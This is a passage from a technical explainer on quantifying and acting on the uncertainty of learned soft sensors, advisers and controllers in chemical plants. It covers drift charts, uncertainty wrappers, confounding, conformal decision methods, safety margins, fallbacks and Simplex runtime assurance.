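A different chart can't shorten the delay much. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting $k$ to half the bias of interest gives the fastest detection of any chart with the same interval between false alarms. The plant can shorten the delay by sampling more often. Six samples a day, as in the earlier examples, would cut it from 3.5 days to 1.7. The plant can also start the sum at 2.5 instead of zero after a restart or a repair. If the model is already biased by one standard deviation then, the average delay falls from 10.4 to 6.35 samples. The interval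 between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 samples.

These figures assume independent errors. If a feed disturbance causes six consecutive errors of 1.5 standard deviations, the sum rises from zero to 6 and triggers an alarm, even though the model has not changed. On correlated plant data, false alarms will come much more often than once every 155 days unless engineers raise the threshold, which delays detection.

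### What protects the plant before the alarm?

The damage during the delay depends on the size of the bias. At normal load, the running example has a standard deviation of 0.032 percentage points. If the estimates are too low by that amount, the 95% intervals still contain about 83% of laboratory results. The chance that the outlet exceeds the 0.40% limit when the estimate is 0.30% rises from below 0.1% to about 1.7%. That risk may be tolerable for three and a half days. The earlier case of an aged catalyst is worse, because the outlet contains 0.45% carbon monoxide while the screen shows 0.30%. The chart takes about two samples to detect this bias, or roughly a day including the analysis, and the carbon monoxide is over the limit throughout.

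Protection during that day has to come from something that does not use the estimate. Fixed limits on how far software may cut the steam flow keep the software from making the error worse. A second physical measurement, such as the temperature rise from methanation, can reveal the error sooner. Methanation of the leftover carbon monoxide releases about 206 kJ per mole, so an extra 0.15% carbon monoxide would warm the gas by roughly 10 °C. Traces of carbon dioxide also react, so the temperature rise does not measure carbon monoxide alone, but it responds much faster than the laboratory.

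### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed the uncertainty wrapper (Kläs and Sembach, 2019), which combines several of these checks around a finished model. The wrapper separates three sources of error. Model fit covers errors that remain under good conditions, input quality covers the effect of poor inputs, and scope compliance covers use outside the intended conditions.

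Most published wrappers are for classifiers, whose outputs are right or wrong. For the ammonia model, engineers would first have to define a wrong estimate, for example one more than 0.06 percentage points from the laboratory result. A decision tree then sorts past cases by factors that affect the error rate, such as how fast temperatures are changing or how long ago a technician calibrated the analyser. These factors need not be inputs to the model. Each final group, or leaf, gets an upper confidence limit $u$ for its error rate. If 20 of 200 calibration cases were wrong, the 95% limit solves

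$$P\left(\mathrm{Bin}(200,u)\le 20\right) = 0.05$$

which gives about 14%, where the observed rate is 10%. Cruder formulas cost more. In a simulation with 200 cases and a true rate of 10%, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found an average limit of 14.3% with this exact method and 18.7% with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded errors. Even a leaf with 50 cases and no errors has a limit of 8.8% at 99% confidence.

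A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability $u_s$ that the case is outside the model's scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests that, for traffic signs, this part might check the vehicle's GPS position against the intended area. A plant could check load, feedstock and catalyst age, or use a statistical distance, as Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* does for traffic signs and person detection. If every estimate outside the scope counts as wrong, the total uncertainty is $1-(1-u)(1-u_s)$, where $u$ is the leaf's uncertainty. If $u$ is 14% and $u_s$ is 10%, the total is about 23%.

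A wrapper leaves the estimate unchanged and limits how often estimates in each leaf are wrong, with a stated confidence for the one calibration set that the plant has. A conformal guarantee instead concerns an interval and holds on average over operating conditions and calibration sets. With 20 leaves at 99% confidence each, all the wrapper's limits hold together with a probability of at least about 82%. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found that wrappers gave the more reliable uncertainties for single predictions. They also found that, for sets of possible answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to individual cases.

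Both guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so neither covers an untried load. The wrapper therefore depends on its scope estimate to detect such a load, and that estimate is hard to calibrate because a plant has few laboratory results from outside the scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) did not test the scope estimate, because all its samples were in scope. The study wrapped networks that identify types of blood cell and calibrated the wrappers on about 2.3 million measured events from 33 donors. For lymphocytes, the best version reduced the mean squared error of the stated probabilities from 0.00311 to 0.00279. Errors may well cluster by donor, in which case the confidence limits rest on far fewer than 2.3 million independent cases.

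### Adapting the model or freezing it

If conditions change permanently, the plant can keep updating the model instead of repeatedly rejecting its estimates. Choi and colleagues compared frozen and adapting models on two sets of wafers (899 and 5,798) from an etching process. Their method, GRAPE, keeps a fixed linear model and adds two small corrections. One adjusts the weights of features associated with past errors. The other adds a moving average of recent errors, kept separately for each machine and chamber. The researchers trained on the oldest quarter of the data and kept the latest 60% for a blind test.

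In that test, GRAPE reduced the root mean squared error of the frozen linear model from 1.30 to 0.21 on the first data set and from 1.14 to 0.80 on the second. On an earlier stretch of the first data set, before the large shift, the two errors were almost equal at 0.17 and 0.16, so adaptation mattered only after conditions changed. Even with GRAPE, the model explained only 21% of the variance in the second blind test. The experiment also assumes that the true value arrives after every wafer, but real factories measure only a sample of wafers.

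Most of the gain came from the moving average. Without it, the errors were 1.23 and 1.13, almost as large as those of the frozen model. But a moving average corrects for a failing sensor just as readily as for a new raw material. Choi and colleagues did not test equipment faults or report false alarms, so their results don't show how often the moving average would correct for a fault.

Correcting a model's bias could hide a fault, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a drifting analyser makes the ammonia model's bias grow by 0.05 standard deviations per sample, and a moving average corrects the estimate by a fifth of each new error. The corrected error settles at $0.05/0.2 = 0.25$ standard deviations. By the table above, a CUSUM chart of the corrected errors would take about 139 samples, or 46 days, to give an alarm, by which time the uncorrected bias would be about seven standard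 deviations. A chart of the frozen model's errors would give an alarm after roughly 24 samples, or eight days.

The corrected estimate stays close to the laboratory results, so product quality may not suffer at first. But nobody repairs the analyser, and any controller or alarm that uses its reading directly gets a wrong value. If the laboratory is at fault, for example because of a bad reference gas, adaptation makes the estimate itself worse because the updated model learns the laboratory's new error. A frozen model's estimates would keep differing from the laboratory results until somebody investigated.

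A plant can get most of both benefits by showing operators the adapted estimate and running the CUSUM chart on a frozen copy of the model. This is easy with GRAPE because its fixed prediction and its corrections are separate numbers, so engineers can also set an alarm on the size of the correction. This setup produces more alarms, because after a harmless but lasting change, such as a new supplier, the frozen copy keeps triggering them until engineers confirm the cause and reset the chart.

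## How much confidence can be attached to a recommended action?

A model's recommendations can be bad even when the model is within its valid range and its intervals contain 95% of the laboratory results. Those intervals describe the outlet gas on days when operators ran the plant in their usual way. A recommendation depends on a prediction about the effect of a change, for example that the outlet will stay below 0.40% carbon monoxide if somebody cuts the steam flow now.

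### What happened and what would happen

Let $Y(a)$ be the result the plant would get today under setting $a$. The plant observes $Y(a)$ only for the setting it uses. Its records give $P(Y \mid A=a)$, the distribution of results on days when operators chose $a$. Recommending a setting requires $P(Y(a))$, the distribution of results if the plant used $a$ whether or not operators would have chosen it. The two distributions differ if something influences both the operators' choice and the result, which is called confounding.

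The earlier example, in which operators added steam to offset disturbances, showed that confounding can reverse the apparent effect of steam. It can also make a calibrated probability useless for choosing a setting. Suppose the feed is good on 100 days and poor on 100 others, and none of the 26 instruments can tell the difference. The supplier warns the operators about poor feed, so they add steam on 80% of the poor days and 20% of the good ones. The table counts the days above the 0.40% limit (all figures are invented):

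| Feed | Normal steam | Extra steam |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 of 80 (5%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Poor | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All days | 14 of 100 (14%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

Extra steam lowers the risk with either feed, but it looks harmful in the totals. A model that predicts a 14% risk for normal steam and 24% for extra steam is perfectly calibrated on this record, and an advisory system built on it would recommend normal steam. If the plant followed that advice every day, the risk would be the average of 5% and 50%, or 27.5%, about twice the predicted figure. With extra steam every day, it would be 15%. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the error, because the operators chose the steam in the same way in those records.

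If the plant records the feed quality, engineers can compare the settings separately for each feed and then average over all days. This corrects only for recorded reasons for choosing a setting, and it requires both settings to have been used with each feed. A trial that randomly assigns one of two safe settings has neither limitation. If extra steam lowers the daily average by 0.04 percentage points, and days vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, about 35 days at each setting would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

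### Choosing the option that looks best

Advisory software usually compares many settings and proposes the one with the best estimate. Suppose ten settings are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then too high by 1.54 on average. A 95% lower bound lies 1.645 below each estimate, and the bound for the chosen setting fails whenever the largest of the ten errors exceeds 1.645. The probability of that is

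$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Each of the ten bounds is calibrated, but the only one the operator sees fails 40% of the time.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are equally good and the chosen one is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. The curse weakens when one option is clearly better. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the choice is right 73% of the time and the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the choice is right 92% of the time and the overrating falls to 0.21. In a plant that engineers have tuned for years, most of the remaining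 options are probably close to equal, so the curse will be near its strongest.

The search for polyvinyl alcohol settings described earlier is vulnerable to this problem because the same model chose the settings and predicted their success. A mediocre model could also have predicted success for every lot.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average. If the true values of the settings vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the estimates have error variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected value for an estimate $V$ is

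$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the best-looking of ten settings has an average measured lead of 2.18 over the mean, but its true lead averages 1.09, so halving the measured lead removes the bias. This correction requires $\tau$, which engineers have to estimate from the same limited data. A simpler check is to measure again at the chosen setting, because the new result did not influence the choice.

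Conformal intervals have the same weakness. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can be far below the stated level for cases selected as interesting. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) confirmed this on data on the length of intensive-care stays, where ordinary conformal intervals were overconfident for the selected patients. The paper's method restored the stated coverage by calibrating each selected case only on past cases that could have taken its place in the selection. A plant could use this method to choose which batches to inspect. Choosing a new setting is harder, because there may be no past results for it.

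### Why recommended settings have little data behind them

The largest savings often come from settings at the edge of past experience. Suppose each step down in steam flow raises the outlet by an estimated 0.02 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.01. For a cut of one step, the error in the slope adds almost nothing to the usual standard deviation of 0.032. For a cut of six steps, the slope error alone has a standard deviation of 0.06, and the combined standard deviation rises to 0.068. A 95% interval calibrated at the usual settings would then contain the result only about 64% of the time. Even that figure assumes that the effect of steam stays linear over all six steps.

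### Predictive control with a safety margin

Lee and colleagues give the usual cost that model predictive control minimises over the next $h$ steps. For one output and one input, it is

$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{h} w_y\,(r_{k+i} - y_{k+i})^2 + \sum_{i=0}^{h-1} w_u\,u_{k+i}^2$$

where $r$ is the target, and the weights $w_y$ and $w_u$ balance accuracy against control effort. This cost ignores uncertainty. Chance-constrained control adds a condition such as $P(y \le 0.40) \ge 0.95$. If the errors are normal, this becomes a limit on the estimate, $\mu + 1.645\,\sigma \le 0.40$, so the controller has to keep the estimate below 0.347% at normal load and below 0.260% at half load. Robust control instead requires the limit to hold for every disturbance in a fixed set, for example every error up to 0.10 points. It provides no probability of its own, so its reliability depends on how often real disturbances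 stay inside the set.

The acceptable risk depends on the costs. Jiang and Yang give a rule for approving manufacturing processes that also fits recommendations. If a wrong acceptance costs $c_{FA}$ and a wrong refusal costs $c_{FR}$, accept when the probability of failure is at most

$$\frac{c_{FR}}{c_{FA}+c_{FR}}$$

If exceeding the limit costs 19 times as much as needlessly refusing to save steam, the threshold is 5%.

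A margin can make the control problem unsolvable. Lee and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a slack variable that lets the controller violate a constraint subject to a penalty. At the steps where it does so, the stated 95% confidence no longer holds.

Sharma and Katewa (2026), in *Minimum-Energy Control for Stochastic Linear Systems*, tested a conformal margin in simulation. Their controller has to bring a noisy system with four states close to a target in six steps, using as little control effort as possible. It must meet a tolerance of 2.4 with a probability of at least 60%. When they estimated the system from experiments and treated the estimates as exact, the controller met the tolerance less often than required. An optimiser's solution usually lies right at the constraint, so any error that makes the constraint look looser than it is leads to a miss.

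The conformal version sets aside 60 of 100 experiments and takes the 60% quantile $q$ of their prediction errors. The controller must then bring the predicted final state within $2.4 - q$ of the target, so the true final state is within 2.4 of the target whenever the prediction error is at most $q$. This version met its requirement over 2,000 simulated runs. The comparison with the first controller is imperfect because that controller's tolerance applied to errors scaled by the noise, while this one's applied to unscaled errors.

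The guarantee also assumes that the optimised inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, which is false because the calibration inputs were random and the optimised ones came from the estimated model. The margin is conservative, which may explain why the controller still met its requirement. A failure probability of 0.4 is also far too high for a safety limit, and no input in this example could have reduced it below 0.3.

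Sharma and Katewa's experiments set the inputs deliberately, which avoids confounding. A controller trained on operators' records could have the wrong sign for the effect of steam. A wider margin would then make the controller cut steam earlier and so raise the carbon monoxide that the margin is meant to limit.

### Trying settings in small steps

Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings by trying them. A Gaussian process, or another model with stated uncertainty, predicts the result at each untried setting. The software picks a promising setting, the plant runs it, and the result updates the model. With a safety constraint, the software considers only settings whose predicted upper bound for the outlet gas is below the limit.

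In the steam example, an outlet now at 0.30% would rise by an estimated 0.02 percentage points for each step the flow is cut, with a standard error of 0.01 points per step. If the estimate plus two standard errors must stay within the 0.40% limit, a cut of $k$ steps must satisfy $0.30 + 0.04k \le 0.40$, so the first trial may cut the flow by two steps. Its result reduces the uncertainty, so the next trial can go further.

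This approach handles the three difficulties better than a search through old records. The software sets the steam itself, so the operators' past reasons matter less, although a trial can still coincide with a change in the feed. If the plant tries an overrated setting, the result is worse than predicted and the model corrects its estimate. Small steps also keep each trial close to existing data. The weak point is the model's uncertainty, because a Gaussian process with too long a length-scale will have bounds that are too narrow and may allow an unsafe first step.

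Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, found that recalibrating the model let the search reach the optimum in fewer steps, both on standard test functions and when tuning other learning algorithms. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies conformal corrections to the safety constraint.

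In 2025, researchers at Graz University of Technology ran a test closer to industry, modelling the constraints for optimising carbide-free bainitic steel. They used conformal prediction to produce the intervals, a model of the errors to vary their width, and a distance measure to flag unfamiliar compositions. Standard Gaussian processes were often miscalibrated, and the new intervals were better calibrated and narrower. On the real data, the researchers tested only the constraint models, not the steels that an optimiser would recommend.

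### Conformal methods for decisions

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, limits the average loss from a decision rule instead of the rate at which intervals miss. The engineer chooses a margin $\lambda$ such that the loss in each past case, $L_i(\lambda)$, lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as $\lambda$ grows. The method takes the smallest margin for which

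$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If past and new cases are exchangeable, the expected loss in the next case is at most $\alpha$. Suppose the plant takes an extra gas sample whenever the estimate exceeds $0.40 - \lambda$, and the loss is 1 if the outlet is over the limit and nobody took a sample. With 99 past cases and $\alpha = 5\%$, the method uses the smallest margin $\lambda$ that leaves at most four such failures among those cases.

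This works because taking a sample does not change the gas, so the engineer can work out from the records what each margin would have achieved. If $\lambda$ were instead a margin for cutting steam, the records would not show what the outlet would have been under a different margin, and the engineer would need a causal model to estimate the missing losses.

Conformal decision theory (Lekeufack and colleagues, 2024) learns from the losses that its own decisions cause. It adjusts a single number $\lambda$, for instance how far the software may cut steam below the usual flow, in per cent:

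$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the outlet exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is the target failure rate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 5$, each failure reduces the permitted cut by almost 5 percentage points, and each success adds 0.05 points. If $\lambda$ starts at 10 and never falls below −5 (5% more steam than usual), the failure rate over 1,000 results is at most 1.3%.

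The bound does not require exchangeable data, but it does require a setting cautious enough to stop the failures and engineers who know which direction is cautious. If they trusted the confounded record above, they would treat less steam as safer and cut it after each failure, which would lead to another. Like adaptive conformal inference, the method controls a long-run average and gives no probability for an individual recommendation. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, add that the method covers only decisions set by a single number.

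### Which interval suits a cautious user?

Kiyani and colleagues ask what kind of uncertainty statement a decision-maker should request. They suggest a calibrated probability forecast for someone who wants the best average result. For someone who wants a result that is good enough with probability $1-\alpha$, they prove that prediction sets suffice when combined with a max-min rule, which chooses the action whose worst result within the set is best.

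Suppose the ammonia plant at half load can send its gas to the reactor or burn it as fuel. Sending it earns 10 if carbon monoxide is below 0.40% and loses 10 otherwise, while burning it always earns 6 (these figures are invented). The estimate is 0.30% with a standard deviation of 0.085 percentage points, so the chance of exceeding the limit is 12%. Sending the gas earns 7.6 on average, more than the 6 from burning it, so a risk-neutral manager would send it. A cautious manager who wants the whole 95% interval to be below the limit would burn it, because the interval runs from 0.13% to 0.47%.

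The shape of the interval also affects the recommended action. If the manager accepts a 15% risk, the central 85% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.42% and still leads to burning the gas. The one-sided interval "below 0.39%" also holds with 85% probability, but it justifies sending the gas. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) similarly explains that any set with the required coverage supports a valid guarantee, but the set must be designed for the decision to support the best one.

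This kind of caution has a serious flaw for a safety limit because it does not account for how bad the remaining cases are. If the loss from exceeding the limit were 1,000 instead of 10, the manager who accepts a 15% risk would still send the gas, and the average loss would be 111. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses this by minimising a worst-case expected loss that includes results outside the prediction set.

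Kiyani and colleagues assume that the action does not change the quantity being predicted. That is reasonable for burning the gas but wrong for steam. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, give each action $a$ its own set $C(x,a)$ and show why coverage for each action separately is not enough. With ten settings and 95% coverage for each, the chosen setting is guaranteed only 50%, since all the misses could occur when that setting is chosen. They therefore require coverage for the action $\pi(x)$ that the max-min rule selects:

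$$P\left(Y(\pi(X)) \in C(X, \pi(X))\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This is the guarantee an operator needs, because it accounts for both the action's effect and its selection. Zheng and Jin's method kept its stated coverage in simulations and in an email-marketing experiment, and it outperformed existing methods. Applying it to plant records would be harder because the method weights past cases, and weighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons behind past actions. The guarantee would also fail if the process drifted after calibration.

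### Recipes from a model run backwards

*Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues, 2026) shows how these problems combine in real production data. A phototransistor converts light into an amplified current, and its gain measures the amplification. A production run takes months, so engineers want to know in advance which recipe will give a desired gain. The researchers fitted a model to 13 or 14 runs from a cleanroom in Trento, Italy, then searched a grid of 3,750 recipes for those predicted to reach a target gain.

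In a search for recipes with a gain within 5% of 1,100, the model accepted none of the 1,250 with the lowest implant dose, 662 with the middle dose and all 1,250 with the highest. Despite this clear split by dose, the model was poor at predicting runs it had not seen. When each run was left out in turn, it explained only about 11% of the variance, and its typical error was about 115 gain units. If errors are normal with that spread, a recipe predicted to hit 1,100 exactly would land within 5% of it only about 37% of the time. The search accepts any recipe whose prediction, plus or minus one standard error, touches the target range, but that standard error describes the recipe's average effect and leaves out most of the variation between runs.

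The grid also includes a wafer's position in the run as a setting. On average, gain fell by 3.7 units per position. But the correlation between position and gain ranged from +0.89 to −0.83 within single runs, so moving a wafer in the recommended direction could easily make its gain worse. Dose has a less erratic relationship with gain, but it is constant within a run, so its apparent effect is based on about a dozen independent cases, in which other conditions may have changed along with it.

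The software labels each recipe with high, medium or low trust, based on the standard deviation of a Gaussian process. Amirabgir and colleagues state that a high label means the data contain comparable recipes, but does not imply any particular coverage. They present the search as a way to rule out unpromising recipes before a run, which is a reasonable use for evidence of this quality.

### Reinforcement-learning controllers

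A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions bring the highest total reward. It can output two numbers that look like confidence. One is the probability of choosing an action. A value of 95% for a valve position means that the controller would choose that position in 95% of identical situations. This probability reflects how the controller was trained and doesn't measure how often the action succeeds. The other number is the expected total reward, which applies to the simulator and is valid for the plant only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

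The expected reward also suffers from the optimizer's curse. In Q-learning, a common method, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$. Taking the highest estimate adds a bias at every step. With ten equally good actions, fresh errors with a standard deviation of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the total bias $b$ satisfies

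$$b = 0.9\,(b + 1.54), \qquad b \approx 13.9$$

which is nine times the bias from a single choice. Developers can reduce it by using one network to choose the action and a separately trained one to value it.

### Language-model advisers

Amirabgir and colleagues also built an assistant that lets engineers ask for recipes in plain language. A language model, Llama 3.1, interprets the question and calls the prediction software. Every gain, recipe and trust label in the answer is meant to come from that software, and the assistant shows which tool it called and what the tool returned so that an engineer can check the numbers. This design guards against invented figures, but it does not improve the calibration of the trust labels. The assistant could also misinterpret a question and return a correct answer to a different one, and the researchers have not tested its conversational reliability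 in a controlled study.

When a language model states its own confidence, as in "90% confident", the phrase is generated text, and nothing ties it to results in the plant. The probability the model assigns to a word measures how likely that word is to come next in the text. Developers can ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This measures consistency, so, as with an ensemble, it does not reveal an error that all the answers share.

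A plant can test a software adviser's stated confidence only by comparing it with the results of the adviser's recommendations, and operators' vetoes distort that comparison. Suppose the adviser makes 200 recommendations at 90% confidence, 50 of which would fail if carried out. Operators reject 50 recommendations, including 35 of the bad ones. Of the 150 they carry out, 15 fail, so the adviser appears perfectly calibrated at 90%. If the plant then lets the adviser act without approval, the success rate falls to 75%.

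## What should happen when confidence is low?

When an estimate is uncertain, the simplest rule is to keep it below the limit by a margin based on its stated standard deviation. If that margin becomes too large to be practical, or the model is outside its valid range, the plant needs another response, such as taking a laboratory sample or switching to a simpler controller.

### From standard deviation to safety margin

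Suppose the engineers tolerate a 1% chance that the outlet exceeds 0.40% carbon monoxide, and round the standard deviation at normal load to 0.03 percentage points (invented figures, like the others for the ammonia plant below). For normal errors, the chance constraint described earlier then needs a margin of 2.33 standard deviations instead of the 1.645 for a 5% risk, so the highest acceptable estimate is

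$$0.40 - 2.33 \times 0.03 \approx 0.33\%$$

If the real standard deviation is 0.05, the same estimate is only 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 standard deviations below the limit, and the chance of exceeding it is about 8%. A plant whose screen showed 0.33% all year, with six laboratory samples a day, would find about 22 samples over the limit in the first case and about 177 in the second.

The target must be even lower because no controller holds an estimate perfectly steady. If the estimate fluctuates around its target with a standard deviation of 0.02, independently of its error, the combined standard deviation is 0.036 and the target falls to about 0.316%.

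Metrologists use the same calculation to decide whether a measured item meets a specification. JCGM 106, a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012), sets out the rules. In its terms, the limit on the true value (0.40%) is the tolerance limit, the limit on the measured value (0.33%) is the acceptance limit, and the gap between them is the guard band. In one worked example, a diode whose measured voltage lies 1.4 standard deviations inside its limit conforms with 92% probability, which matches the 8% risk above.

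The guide describes three ways to place the acceptance limit:

| Decision rule | Acceptance limit for carbon monoxide | Chance of exceeding 0.40% at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 0.40% | 50% |
| Guarded acceptance, two standard deviations | 0.34% | 2.3% |
| Guarded rejection, 2.33 standard deviations | 0.47% | 99% |

Guarded rejection suits cases that call for clear evidence before a negative action. In the guide's example of a speeding ticket, a radar reading must reach about 107 km/h to show with 99.9% probability that a driver exceeded 100 km/h. Guarded acceptance suits the plant because the aim is to protect a catalyst. JCGM leaves the choice of limits to business or policy. Under Jiang and Yang's cost rule, a 1% risk of exceeding the limit is acceptable if exceeding it costs 99 times as much as needless caution.

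JCGM 106 assumes that the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic effect it recognises. If an estimator reads 0.15 points low because the catalyst has aged, that assumption fails, and a guard band of 0.07 is too small to protect the plant.

When the right standard deviation is unknown, software can adjust the margin using plant data. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) presents a way to add this adjustment to any existing controller and applies it to the continuous production of therapeutic antibodies. The method needs no prior knowledge of the uncertainty, but it handles only soft constraints, which the process may occasionally violate. It should not be used to set the margin for a dangerous limit, because the process could exceed that limit while the margin is being adjusted.

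A predictive controller can also recompute the margin at every step, as *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does for batch processes. The paper turns selected constraints into penalties, which removes the guarantee that those constraints will hold, just as slack variables do.

### Responses other than a wider margin

At half load, where the standard deviation is 0.085, the acceptable estimate falls to about 0.20%. The shift unit may be unable to get there, or may need more steam than the plant can spare. The plant then has to choose among other responses, each with its own requirements:

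| Response | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margin | A trustworthy standard deviation and room to move | Does not cover an unknown bias |
| Laboratory sample | Staff, an analyser and a safe way to wait | The result describes the past |
| Abstention | Somebody or something else that can decide | May discard the first sign of a fault |
| Simpler controller | Working sensors of its own and enough time | Usually less efficient |
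| Hold the last safe setting | A process that stays safe if nothing moves | Conditions may change |
| Shutdown | A tested route to a safe state | Lost production and a risky restart |

A laboratory result with a standard deviation of 0.02 would cut the uncertainty at half load to about a quarter of its original value, but only for the moment when staff drew the sample. If the analysis takes eight hours, the plant needs another response in the meantime.

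Abstaining is simple when the model only advises. The screen should then show that no estimate is available instead of leaving up the old number, which an operator could mistake for a current one. A model that controls a valve can abstain only if something else sets the valve's position. In fault detection, abstaining can also lead to missed faults, as it did in the tests by Mohammadi and colleagues.

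Holding the last setting is often a poor substitute for a controller. If the feed to a reactor increases while the cooling valve stays put, the reactor heats up. If a tank receives 2 cubic metres an hour more than it releases and has room for 10 more, it overflows after five hours even if no valve moves. At Texas City, holding all the valves in place would have kept filling the tower. The last setting may also result from the bad estimate, for example if software has spent a day cutting steam because of that estimate. A safer choice is the last setting that a laboratory result confirmed, provided load, feed and catalyst are still similar.

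Shutting down the plant ends the immediate exposure, but the plant then has to restart, which is when learned estimates tend to be least reliable. Burning the gas as fuel instead may protect the ammonia catalyst without stopping the whole plant.

### Abstaining on a whole controller

A plant can also apply abstention before it installs a controller. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a test for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The method runs each candidate in simulation, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and a network turns the results into a predicted risk $\hat p$. A conformal correction $q$, computed from 500 other controllers with known outcomes, allows for underestimated risks. The decision is then

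$$\text{deploy if } \hat p + q \le 0.05, \qquad \text{refuse if } \hat p > 0.05, \qquad \text{abstain otherwise.}$$

After an abstention, a conventional controller runs the process.

The team tested the method on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. They report that 4.4% of approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, and that 88.6% of candidates received a definite answer.

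The formal guarantee is weaker than those figures. It caps at 10% the chance that a candidate is both unsafe and approved, so if the method approves half of all candidates, a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe. The correction $q$ is also the same for every candidate. Safe calibration controllers score zero, so if fewer than 50 of the 500 are unsafe, $q$ is zero and the method never abstains. If $q$ exceeds 0.05, the method approves nothing. Jang and colleagues also note that selecting candidates breaks the exchangeability behind the guarantee, so the guarantee would not hold for a plant that submits only its best-looking controller.

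### Can the fallback act in time?

A fallback protects the plant only if it starts early enough. Suppose that in the worst upset the outlet rises by 0.02 percentage points an hour, the monitor needs one hour to notice, and extra steam needs two more hours to stop the rise. The outlet climbs 0.06 points before the fallback takes effect. With the guard band of 0.07, the upset must begin at an estimate no higher than

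$$0.40 - 0.06 - 0.07 = 0.27\%$$

The plant normally runs at 0.30%, so this fallback would come too late even though it works perfectly once started. The engineers could run the unit at a lower level, notice the upset sooner, or use a faster fallback such as diverting the gas.

CISA wants plants' existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. The procedures should also state how long each action takes. A manual hand-over expected to take 20 minutes may take much longer at night, with one operator and several alarms.

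### A simple controller that can override the learned one

Learned controllers often have no safety guarantee of their own. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the main families. Gaussian processes and Bayesian linear regression can support limits that hold with a stated probability, although the linear regression becomes overconfident if engineers choose the wrong basis functions. The paper lists the guarantees for reinforcement learning without a process model as "none intrinsic".

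The Simplex architecture provides a safety guarantee from outside the learned controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a 20-year-old software design for process control. The learned controller normally runs the process. A decision module checks each proposed action and hands control to a simple, verified controller if the action could lead to danger.

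The check relies on a set of recoverable states, written $\mathcal{R}$. From any state in this set, the simple controller can keep the process within its limits from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a common form,

$$\mathcal{R} = \{x : x^\top P x < 1\}$$

where $x$ is the state, measured from its target, and the matrix $P$ defines an ellipsoid that depends on the simple controller's settings. The decision module must switch before the process leaves $\mathcal{R}$. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), engineers commonly shrink the set by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the time between checks. With a maximum rise of 0.02 points an hour and a check every 15 minutes, that margin is 0.005 points.

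The guarantee holds only if the process starts in a recoverable state, the simple controller and the switching logic are both correct, the valves and sensors work, and real disturbances stay within those assumed in the proof. The proof also concerns the true state, but in a plant with a learned state estimator, the decision module receives only an estimate. Even if the module shrinks $\mathcal{R}$ by 2.33 standard deviations as well, the guarantee holds with only 99% probability at each check, and only if the standard deviation is right. Like shutdown logic, the module also needs some evidence that does not come from the learned controller's estimate, such as the temperature rise from methanation.

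Proving the simple controller safe in advance can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The software looks for a sequence of backup commands that keeps the system safe after the next action. If it finds none in time, it follows the last safe sequence it stored. The team proved the design safe and demonstrated it on groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft, whose controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. In a chemical plant, the reliability of the check would depend on the accuracy of the process model.

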